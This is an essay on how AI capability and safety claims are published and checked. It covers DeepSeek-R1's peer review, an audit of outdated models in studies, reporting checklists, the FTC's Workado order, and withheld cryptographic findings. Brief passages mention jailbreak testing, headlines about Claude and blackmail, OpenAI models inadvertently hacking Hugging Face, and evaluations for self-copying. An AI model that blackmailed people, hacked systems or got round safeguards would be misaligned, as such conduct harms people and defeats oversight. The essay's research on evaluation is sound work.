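Nature's editors argued that other companies should submit their models for peer review too. Their editorial pointed out that none of the most widely used language models had "faced independent peer review in a research journal". They argued that review makes it clearer how a model works and whether it does what its makers claim, and that it can reduce some of the risks. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, agreed that other firms should do the same.

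The R1 case supports the claim that peer review improves clarity, because the reviewers got a company to disclose things it had left out of the preprint, which ordinary readers could not have done. It is weaker support for the claim that review reduces risk, since the model had already been in public use for eight months when the reviewed paper came out.

A researcher in AI governance later published a critical commentary on the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, and explained it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The paper's 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether the data raised problems of bias or copyright. The critic compares this to a chemistry paper that doesn't name its reagents.

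This is a fair complaint, and it limits what readers can conclude from R1's scores, because they can't search the training data for test questions themselves. The critic also objects that the safety tests were all static. Guo and colleagues did test the model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but real attackers can change their methods when one fails. The critic's remaining objection, that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible for harmful output, doesn't affect whether its claims about ability are true.

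### The Frontier Lag audit

Seven months is a long time in AI, and R1's makers had released newer versions before Nature published the paper. Outside researchers may also find that the model they test is already out of date when they begin.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how far behind such studies are. They started with 112,303 records that mentioned language models and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested a language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. The papers date from January 2022 to April 2026 and include both preprints and peer-reviewed work.

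For each paper, the researchers compared the most capable model tested with the best model available to the public at the time. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025.

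To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know when each test took place, and most papers don't say. In the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search for a date, only 18.4% gave one. For the rest they assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Date used for papers that don't give one | Papers | Median gap |
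|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier (main result) | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| None: only papers that state their dates | 746 | 3.52 |

The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over this period, so a gap of 10.45 points equals about ten months of progress, and a gap of 3.52 points equals less than four months. At least a quarter of the papers with stated dates tested the best model then available.

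The smaller figure may be closer to the truth because it doesn't rely on guessed dates. But researchers who record their dates are probably more careful in general, and may also try harder to test a recent model. Without dates for the other papers, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the guesswork and how much from the more careful researchers. The audit gives good evidence that the typical study tests a model behind the best, but poor evidence that the model is a whole generation behind.

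Because of the missing dates, a reader of a 2026 article may be looking at results from 2024 and have no way to find out. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said anywhere in the text whether it was on, though that setting can change a score enormously, as it did for GPT-5 on multiplication. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) gave every configuration detail that Gringras and Salahshoor looked for.

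An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The estimate depends partly on judgment. Two people coded a sample by hand, and the figure would be 50.2% with one person's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's. Such conclusions have become more common over time. Some may be justified, since a study of ten leading models can support broader conclusions about AI than a study of one cheap model, but the audit counts general conclusions from both kinds of study in the same way.

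Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive ones, though they had expected the negative papers to test weaker models. Negative results still go out of date sooner. If a 2023 model could summarize a medical record, a good 2026 model almost certainly can, but a 2023 model's failure is little evidence about models in 2026. A statement such as "AI cannot interpret heart traces" therefore needs a date and a model name even more than a statement that it can.

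They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A study of an old model may be accurate about that model, and the best model of the time might have failed in the same way. They did not rerun any tests. They can't say how much of the gap comes from peer review, because they did not compare reviewed papers with similar unreviewed ones. Other possible causes are the price of the best models and researchers' limited access to them.

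The audit has two weaknesses. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 in their main analysis. Assigning the model by the paper's date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01. They also estimate that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject categories. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall conclusion.

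Better journals may get authors to report more. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier study of 159 papers from leading medical journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of the test. In their own sample, 28% of medical papers gave the date. The leading journals may have asked for the date, or they may have attracted authors who would have given it anyway. Even in those journals, only 15.1% of papers addressed how a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

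### Proposals for stricter reporting

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers using it would state the exact model version, how and when they accessed it, why they chose it over the same company's other models, and what they compared it with. They would also report reasoning settings, tools, harness, prompts, sampling settings and the number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusions match the evidence.

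Journals would reject a paper without review if it omitted the model version, the kind of system the conclusions apply to, or whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that including all three would add about two sentences to most papers. A paper might say: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to low-cost models and not to the best ones available."

The test date is on the checklist but is not one of those three items, which is odd because missing dates caused so much trouble in the audit and authors could report the date in a few words. A document that accompanies the checklist requires both the date and the model version, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two documents.

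Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tougher rules for a narrower group of claims. They want NeurIPS to require reproducible evidence from papers that describe an advanced model as safe enough to release, adequately protected, or below some threshold of danger. The requirement would apply to a paper that used a benchmark score to argue that a model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, but not to one that only reported the score.

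They argue that important claims now come with less evidence than minor ones, reversing the usual pattern. Researchers who publish a minor result about image recognition are expected to share their code and data, while a company that declares a model safe for millions of people may publish only a summary.

Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, with its scope and the materials someone would need to check it, then choose one of three levels of disclosure. The first is to publish everything needed to rerun the test. The second is to show dangerous materials privately to a panel or to approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for what was left out. The third is for materials too sensitive even for private review, and it lets authors mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

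The proposal borrows from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that labels papers by the status of their materials and results. Materials are "available" if other people can obtain them and "reviewed" if someone has examined them, possibly in private. Results are "validated" if someone other than the authors has also obtained them.

The labels are useful because people often treat public weights, public data, peer review and independent checks as the same thing. Anyone can download R1's weights, but its full training data is not available. Reviewers might examine a company's secret test questions and find them sound without running the test. A public dataset may be online for years without anyone opening it.

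NeurIPS could enforce such rules only for papers submitted to it. Most companies make their safety claims in reports that never go to a conference, and some might stop submitting papers if the rules became stricter. The private panels would also need experts with both the knowledge and the security arrangements to handle dangerous material, and few people have both.

### What reviewers catch and what they miss

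Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about 880 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Since the conference accepts about a quarter of papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Acceptance is therefore fairly weak evidence that a paper is better than one that was narrowly rejected.

Peer reviewers also miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) deliberately added nine major errors to each paper they sent to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found about three on average. The study is old and concerns medical trials, but reviewers of AI papers have no more time and often less experience.

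Reviewers also seem to miss exaggerated wording. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far 10,641 claims in machine learning papers went beyond the papers' own evidence. The models rated each claim with and without the reviewers' comments, and seeing the comments raised the average rating by only 0.028. Reviewers may rarely say much about whether the claims in an abstract are too strong, or the AI models may have already noticed what the reviewers noticed. Two people checked only 30 of the ratings each, so this is at most weak evidence.

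AI models may be able to do some of the reviewing, but the evidence conflicts. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, got much less encouraging results from four current models. The models reviewed 200 articles that journals such as Nature, Science and Cell had published in 2026. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another did so for all 200, so they can't both have been right. When Hamroun added one serious flaw to each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

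Both results could be correct. A review can be clearer and more useful than a human one and still miss a serious flaw, and Hamroun did not test people on the same articles. The BMJ reviewers' three out of nine would fall within the models' range, though the errors were different. An editor who wants to use AI reviews should find out how well the particular model does on papers with known errors, because the gap between the best and worst of the four models was large.

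Reviewers do best with problems they can see in the text. They can ask for a missing control, as they did when Kosinski rewrote his theory-of-mind tasks, or for a safety section, as they did with R1. They can also insist on a margin of error or a narrower title, but they don't always do so, judging by how few of the conference papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any measure of uncertainty.

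Peer reviewers are much less likely to catch a problem that is visible only in the data, code or transcripts than one visible in the paper itself. The MIT students found the leaked answers in the curriculum test because they opened the files. A reviewer who read only the paper would have seen a perfect score and a description of the prompts. Even a careful reviewer may have no way of detecting invented data, test questions hidden in a company's training set or attempts that nobody recorded.

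Reviewers also cannot keep a correct result up to date. A paper that accurately reports a failure by GPT-4o may pass review, appear in a good journal a year later, and mislead readers who take it as a description of current AI.

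## Should publication wait for systematic tests?

Suppose a research group sees a model do something that nobody has reported before. The group has one transcript, and a proper test would take four months. Some people think the group should run the test first. Others think it should publish now and include everything it has. A third view is that it can publish whenever it likes, as long as it claims no more than its evidence supports.

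### Testing first

Investors buy shares, managers sign contracts and politicians make speeches based on capability claims that nobody has had time to check. Supporters of testing before publication argue that a later correction can't undo these actions and will reach fewer people than the claim did. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which supposedly put it in the top 10% of test takers. The press covered this widely. Critics soon objected that the evaluation was unsound and that GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training, but the original claim is probably still better known than the objections.

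Researchers can make this worse by repeating such claims uncritically. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) adds that later studies may build on a baseless claim, in which case the damage outlasts the original paper.

Supporters also argue that whoever makes a claim should have to prove it. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI with medicine. US regulators require a new drug's manufacturer to research the risks, report them and wait for approval, rather than sending auditors to find out whether the drug is dangerous. But this rule is about selling drugs, and doctors and drug companies publish early results long before approval, including reports on single patients. The comparison is a good argument for testing a system before people depend on it, but a weaker one for requiring tests before anyone may write about it.

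In preregistration, researchers specify before a study what they will measure and what they expect to find. Olteanu and colleagues recommend it because it prevents researchers from later choosing the measure that makes their results look best. They describe it as a requirement for research that tests a hypothesis, but not for exploratory research that looks for one. Surprising transcripts nearly always come from exploratory research, so the requirement would rarely apply to them.

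Testing before publishing works worst for warnings. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies said organizations such as hospitals and water treatment plants had only months to prepare. If they were right, a seven-month review like DeepSeek-R1's at Nature would have used up most of that time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Although that delay was in acting rather than publishing, people who wait for complete evidence before they speak are likely to make the same mistake.

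A rough calculation shows when a warning should go out before the tests are finished. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the damage people could avoid by hearing it now instead of after the test, and C the cost of a false alarm. Publishing now is better if

pL > (1 − p)C

or, equivalently, if p > C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, a 10% chance that the warning is true is enough. If the claim is that a model writes good poetry, a four-month delay does almost no harm, so L is close to zero and the group may as well wait until it is nearly certain.

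The formula treats each warning separately, but people stop listening to a group that has raised several false alarms. Some warnings also come from companies with something to sell. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies were trying to impress investors before listing their shares while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. *Against credulous AI hype* raises the possibility that Anthropic published its claims about Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to build excitement about a model that wasn't ready. Epoch AI's review later supported some of Anthropic's claims, but few outsiders could have known in April which ones.

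### Publishing early with full records

People who favor early publication argue that models change quickly. Companies can alter or withdraw a model at any time, and Rogers and Luccioni warn that results on such models might no longer hold by the time they are published. The Frontier Lag audit found that the typical study tested models that were behind the best ones available when it came out. Delaying publication by four months for more testing would widen that gap.

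Early publication also lets more people look for mistakes, such as a prompt that contains the answer. The MIT students found that kind of flaw in the curriculum paper within days of getting the files.

Outsiders may not be able to run the large test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warns that independent evaluators already have limited access to models and that stricter security will limit it further. If only the company that built a model can test it thoroughly, requiring thorough tests before publication lets that company decide what the public learns.

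Systematic testing also may not be a good criterion for deciding what to publish. Many published findings in psychology and other fields did not hold up when people repeated the studies. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) concludes from this replication crisis that no small, fixed set of signs reliably separates good science from bad. Preregistration and similar practices make researchers think harder, but researchers can follow all of them and still be wrong. Kosinski's first theory-of-mind study would have met most demands for a systematic test, and its flaws came to light only because he published it.

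False breakthroughs are the main risk of publishing early. Weil announced immediately, and without a record, that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems. An hour with the search results would have helped him more than a four-month study. A list of the papers GPT-5 had found would have shown readers that the solutions were already in print, and Weil might have noticed this himself while writing it.

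The discredited study of materials scientists is a harder case. A supporter of early publication can fairly reply that it broke the condition about full records, because it came without its data. But leading economists praised it anyway. Companies have also relied on readers accepting claims without full records. Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 beat specially trained models on six of seven language reasoning tasks, without naming those models or explaining how it had chosen the tasks. The safety of early publication therefore depends on how willing readers are to discount claims that come without their records.

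### Matching the evidence to the claim

The third view is more about how a claim is worded than when it is published. Researchers need a full record of the setup and of what happened to claim that "in this setup the model did Y", and a sample of models and tasks to claim that "models can do Y".

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, describes how companies test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce that it can reason. Olteanu and colleagues make the same point with two claims that someone might base on one mathematics score, first that the system accurately solves textbook questions in linear algebra, and second that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim also requires a definition of expert-level reasoning and evidence that the test measures it. AI systems have since proved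 major theorems, which makes the second claim much easier to defend, but the textbook score is still not good evidence for it.

A debate in early 2024 tested this view. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, argued in *We need a Science of Evals* that evaluations, or evals, were "much more an art than a science". Companies and governments were starting to use them to decide whether to release a model. If a bad result could cost a company a lot of money, the company might challenge it in court, and Apollo did not think the evidence would be strong enough to withstand the challenge.

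Apollo compared AI testing with aviation, which began with pioneers trying to get off the ground and adopted statistical safety standards after about 1960. It wanted evaluators to be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance in normal use. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 trials without a bad outcome. This figure comes from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on the risk at three divided by the number of trials when no bad outcome occurs.

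In the comments on *We need a Science of Evals*, one reader objected that the post focused mostly on a very demanding kind of claim, "there does not exist a setup X where model M does Y". The reader preferred a simpler standard, "here is a setup X where model M did Y", and thought that even one demonstration of a model copying itself across the internet or designing a biological weapon could be enough to change policy. The reader concluded that evaluators should get very good at finding frightening examples quickly.

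Apollo's researchers replied that they valued both kinds of evidence and that better science would improve demonstrations too. They mainly objected that people will take a failure to find a behavior as proof of its absence, even if evaluators explicitly say it isn't. They expected "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" to be a powerful message, especially when a model's release depended on the results.

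The commenter is right about what a demonstration needs. Apollo is also right about how people read a failed search, and the two points are compatible because Apollo's is about what happens when evaluators have nothing to demonstrate. Successful demonstrations can mislead too, as the headlines about Claude and blackmail showed. Waiting for a larger test would not fix either problem, because people also read too much into benchmark scores from thousands of questions. A clear statement of what the evaluators tried would probably help more than a delay.

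The commenter also argued that planes are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in and design for them, not because someone has proved an upper limit on how badly they can fail. The commenter admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and speed describe most of what a plane will encounter, while people use language models in situations that differ in far more ways.

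Describing the test setup is never enough to support a claim that a model is safe, because many such claims rely on assumptions about things testers have not seen. Barnett and Thiergart identify two of these assumptions. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see weaker forms of an ability before the dangerous form appears.

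Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it can't. They propose testing claims of inability statistically against a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate. At that threshold, supporting the claim takes about 300 trials if the model never succeeds and about 470 if it succeeds once.

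#### A negative finding about an old model

The claim "GPT-4o failed 46 of these 50 tasks in June 2024, with this prompt and no tools" will always be true if the researchers recorded the result accurately. It can become more useful with time, since other people can give the same tasks to a new model and measure the improvement. The broader claim "AI can't do these tasks" may be false before the paper comes out. Matching the claim to the evidence works best in this case, and testing first works worst, because the model gets older while researchers run the tests.

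Rogers and Luccioni wrote in 2024 that "the latest LLMs" still made errors in simple tasks such as adding numbers, citing a source from 2023. Because they didn't name the models, a reader today could easily take the sentence as a description of current ones, although GPT-5 made few such errors at its highest reasoning setting in 2025.

A negative finding can even become outdated for the same model. Another commenter on Apollo's post distinguished what people can get a model to do with today's tools from what they could get it to do in a few years if anyone could download it. A company can't withdraw downloaded weights the way it can switch off an old model on its own servers, and users may keep finding better ways to run them.

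#### A small group without money

A strict rule requiring systematic tests before publication would stop small groups from publishing before it stopped larger ones. Rogers and Luccioni note that most university laboratories, and nearly all students and independent researchers, struggle to reproduce results that need a lot of computing. Groups that can't pay for access to commercial models are also at a severe disadvantage. Rogers and Luccioni recommend studying open models instead, which is good advice for research on how models work but doesn't help a group that has noticed something worrying in a commercial product.

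Under the third view, a small group can publish "the model did this in 4 of 30 attempts" and leave the larger claim to others. If ten groups each make 30 attempts with the same configuration, their combined 300 attempts are as good as one expensive test.

This works only if the groups that saw nothing also publish. Suppose a model does something on 10% of attempts, and many groups try it ten times each. About 65% of them will see it at least once. If only those groups publish, their combined results will show a rate of about 15% instead of 10%. Olteanu and colleagues note that researchers are less likely to report negative results, so a public list where anyone could post a short null result would be useful.

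### A rule that already exists

In the United States, companies need evidence for a claim about a product's performance before they advertise it. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content. It alleged that the tool's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing material.

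The complaint alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. The allegation about evidence matters for the debate about publication because a company can break the rule with a claim that later turns out to be true.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order doesn't prescribe a particular test. The FTC also requires Workado to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and submit compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

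According to FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the official analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. These terms require Workado to test first and to have evidence that matches its claim. If it had good evidence of 98% accuracy on academic papers, it could presumably advertise that.

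The FTC's own figure shows how easily a number can be misinterpreted. An official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is fair if 53% was its accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text. But the official analysis describes 53% as the tool's accuracy on AI-generated text that was not academic. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would be right 74% of the time on an even mixture, which is much better than a coin toss but still far below 98%.

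Workado settled, so no court decided how many texts a company must test or how it should choose them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. The rule is about advertising, so it doesn't apply to a researcher who posts a transcript and has nothing to sell. A launch announcement full of benchmark scores is harder to classify, since it both reports research and promotes a product.

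### When the evidence is too dangerous to publish

All three views assume that the group can show its evidence if it wants to. Sometimes publication would help attackers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic results in detail. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the method. Anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was only a speedup, so checking it took more work by experts.

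On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check these claims because the companies did not name the affected methods and are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

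The statement has some support. In an announcement on December 2, the government referred to the discoveries and called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned, which suggests that they believe the statement. They are also rivals that seldom issue statements together, as Ma notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). But both benefit if people think their models are extraordinarily powerful.

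How much evidence readers need depends on how they will use it. An organization that relies on old cryptography will have to replace it eventually, so it loses fairly little by acting early, while waiting could do a lot of damage. By the earlier formula, even a modest chance that the companies are right justifies starting now.

Someone who wants to know what AI can do in cryptography learns much less. The companies credit researchers who were testing models, which could mean that a model found a weakness from one prompt or helped a team of specialists for months. Readers also don't know how severe the weaknesses are. The announcement falls far short of showing that AI can break the encryption that protects the internet.

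The companies could give more evidence without publishing the details of the attack. If the attack is practical, outside cryptographers could create a new key and ask a company to recover the secret part, and anyone could then check the answer. This wouldn't work for a flaw that reduces the computation an attack needs but leaves it impractical, and attackers would learn which cryptographic method to study. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their write-up now and the write-up itself once most systems have switched to another cryptographic method. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the write-up.

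In July, Anthropic published findings that posed no threat to any system in use. This makes its caution in December more believable, because the findings it withheld then did pose such a threat. But if readers accepted every such explanation, any company could avoid scrutiny by calling its evidence dangerous. Readers can reasonably ask for an independent check, a publication date, or both.

### Facts and values

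Part of the disagreement about timing is about facts that nobody has measured well. Researchers could study several of them directly:

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| How many people who see a claim also see its correction? | Track a sample of claims and corrections in the same news outlets and social networks |
| How often do early claims hold up? | Collect every capability claim from one month and check each of them a year later |
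| Does precise wording stop readers from overgeneralizing? | Show people the same result under randomly chosen titles and ask what they conclude |
| How much does further testing change a result? | Have groups record their first estimate and compare it with the final one |

The argument for testing first would be much weaker if nearly everyone who saw a false claim also saw the correction. The third view depends on wording, so it would look much weaker if precise titles made no difference to what readers concluded.

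Two people who agree on every fact in the table could still give the research group opposite advice, because they may disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose both think a warning has a 30% chance of being true. One thinks a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she would publish at anything above 10%. The other thinks they are equally bad and would wait until the chance was above 50%.

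Whether researchers are responsible for what careless readers make of an accurate report is also a question of values. Apollo thought that evaluators should plan for such readers from the start. A researcher who has stated the limits clearly might reply that the fault lies with whoever ignored them. Secrecy also raises a question of values, because someone has to decide how much public scrutiny to give up for a given gain in security. Companies that profit from that decision probably shouldn't make it alone.
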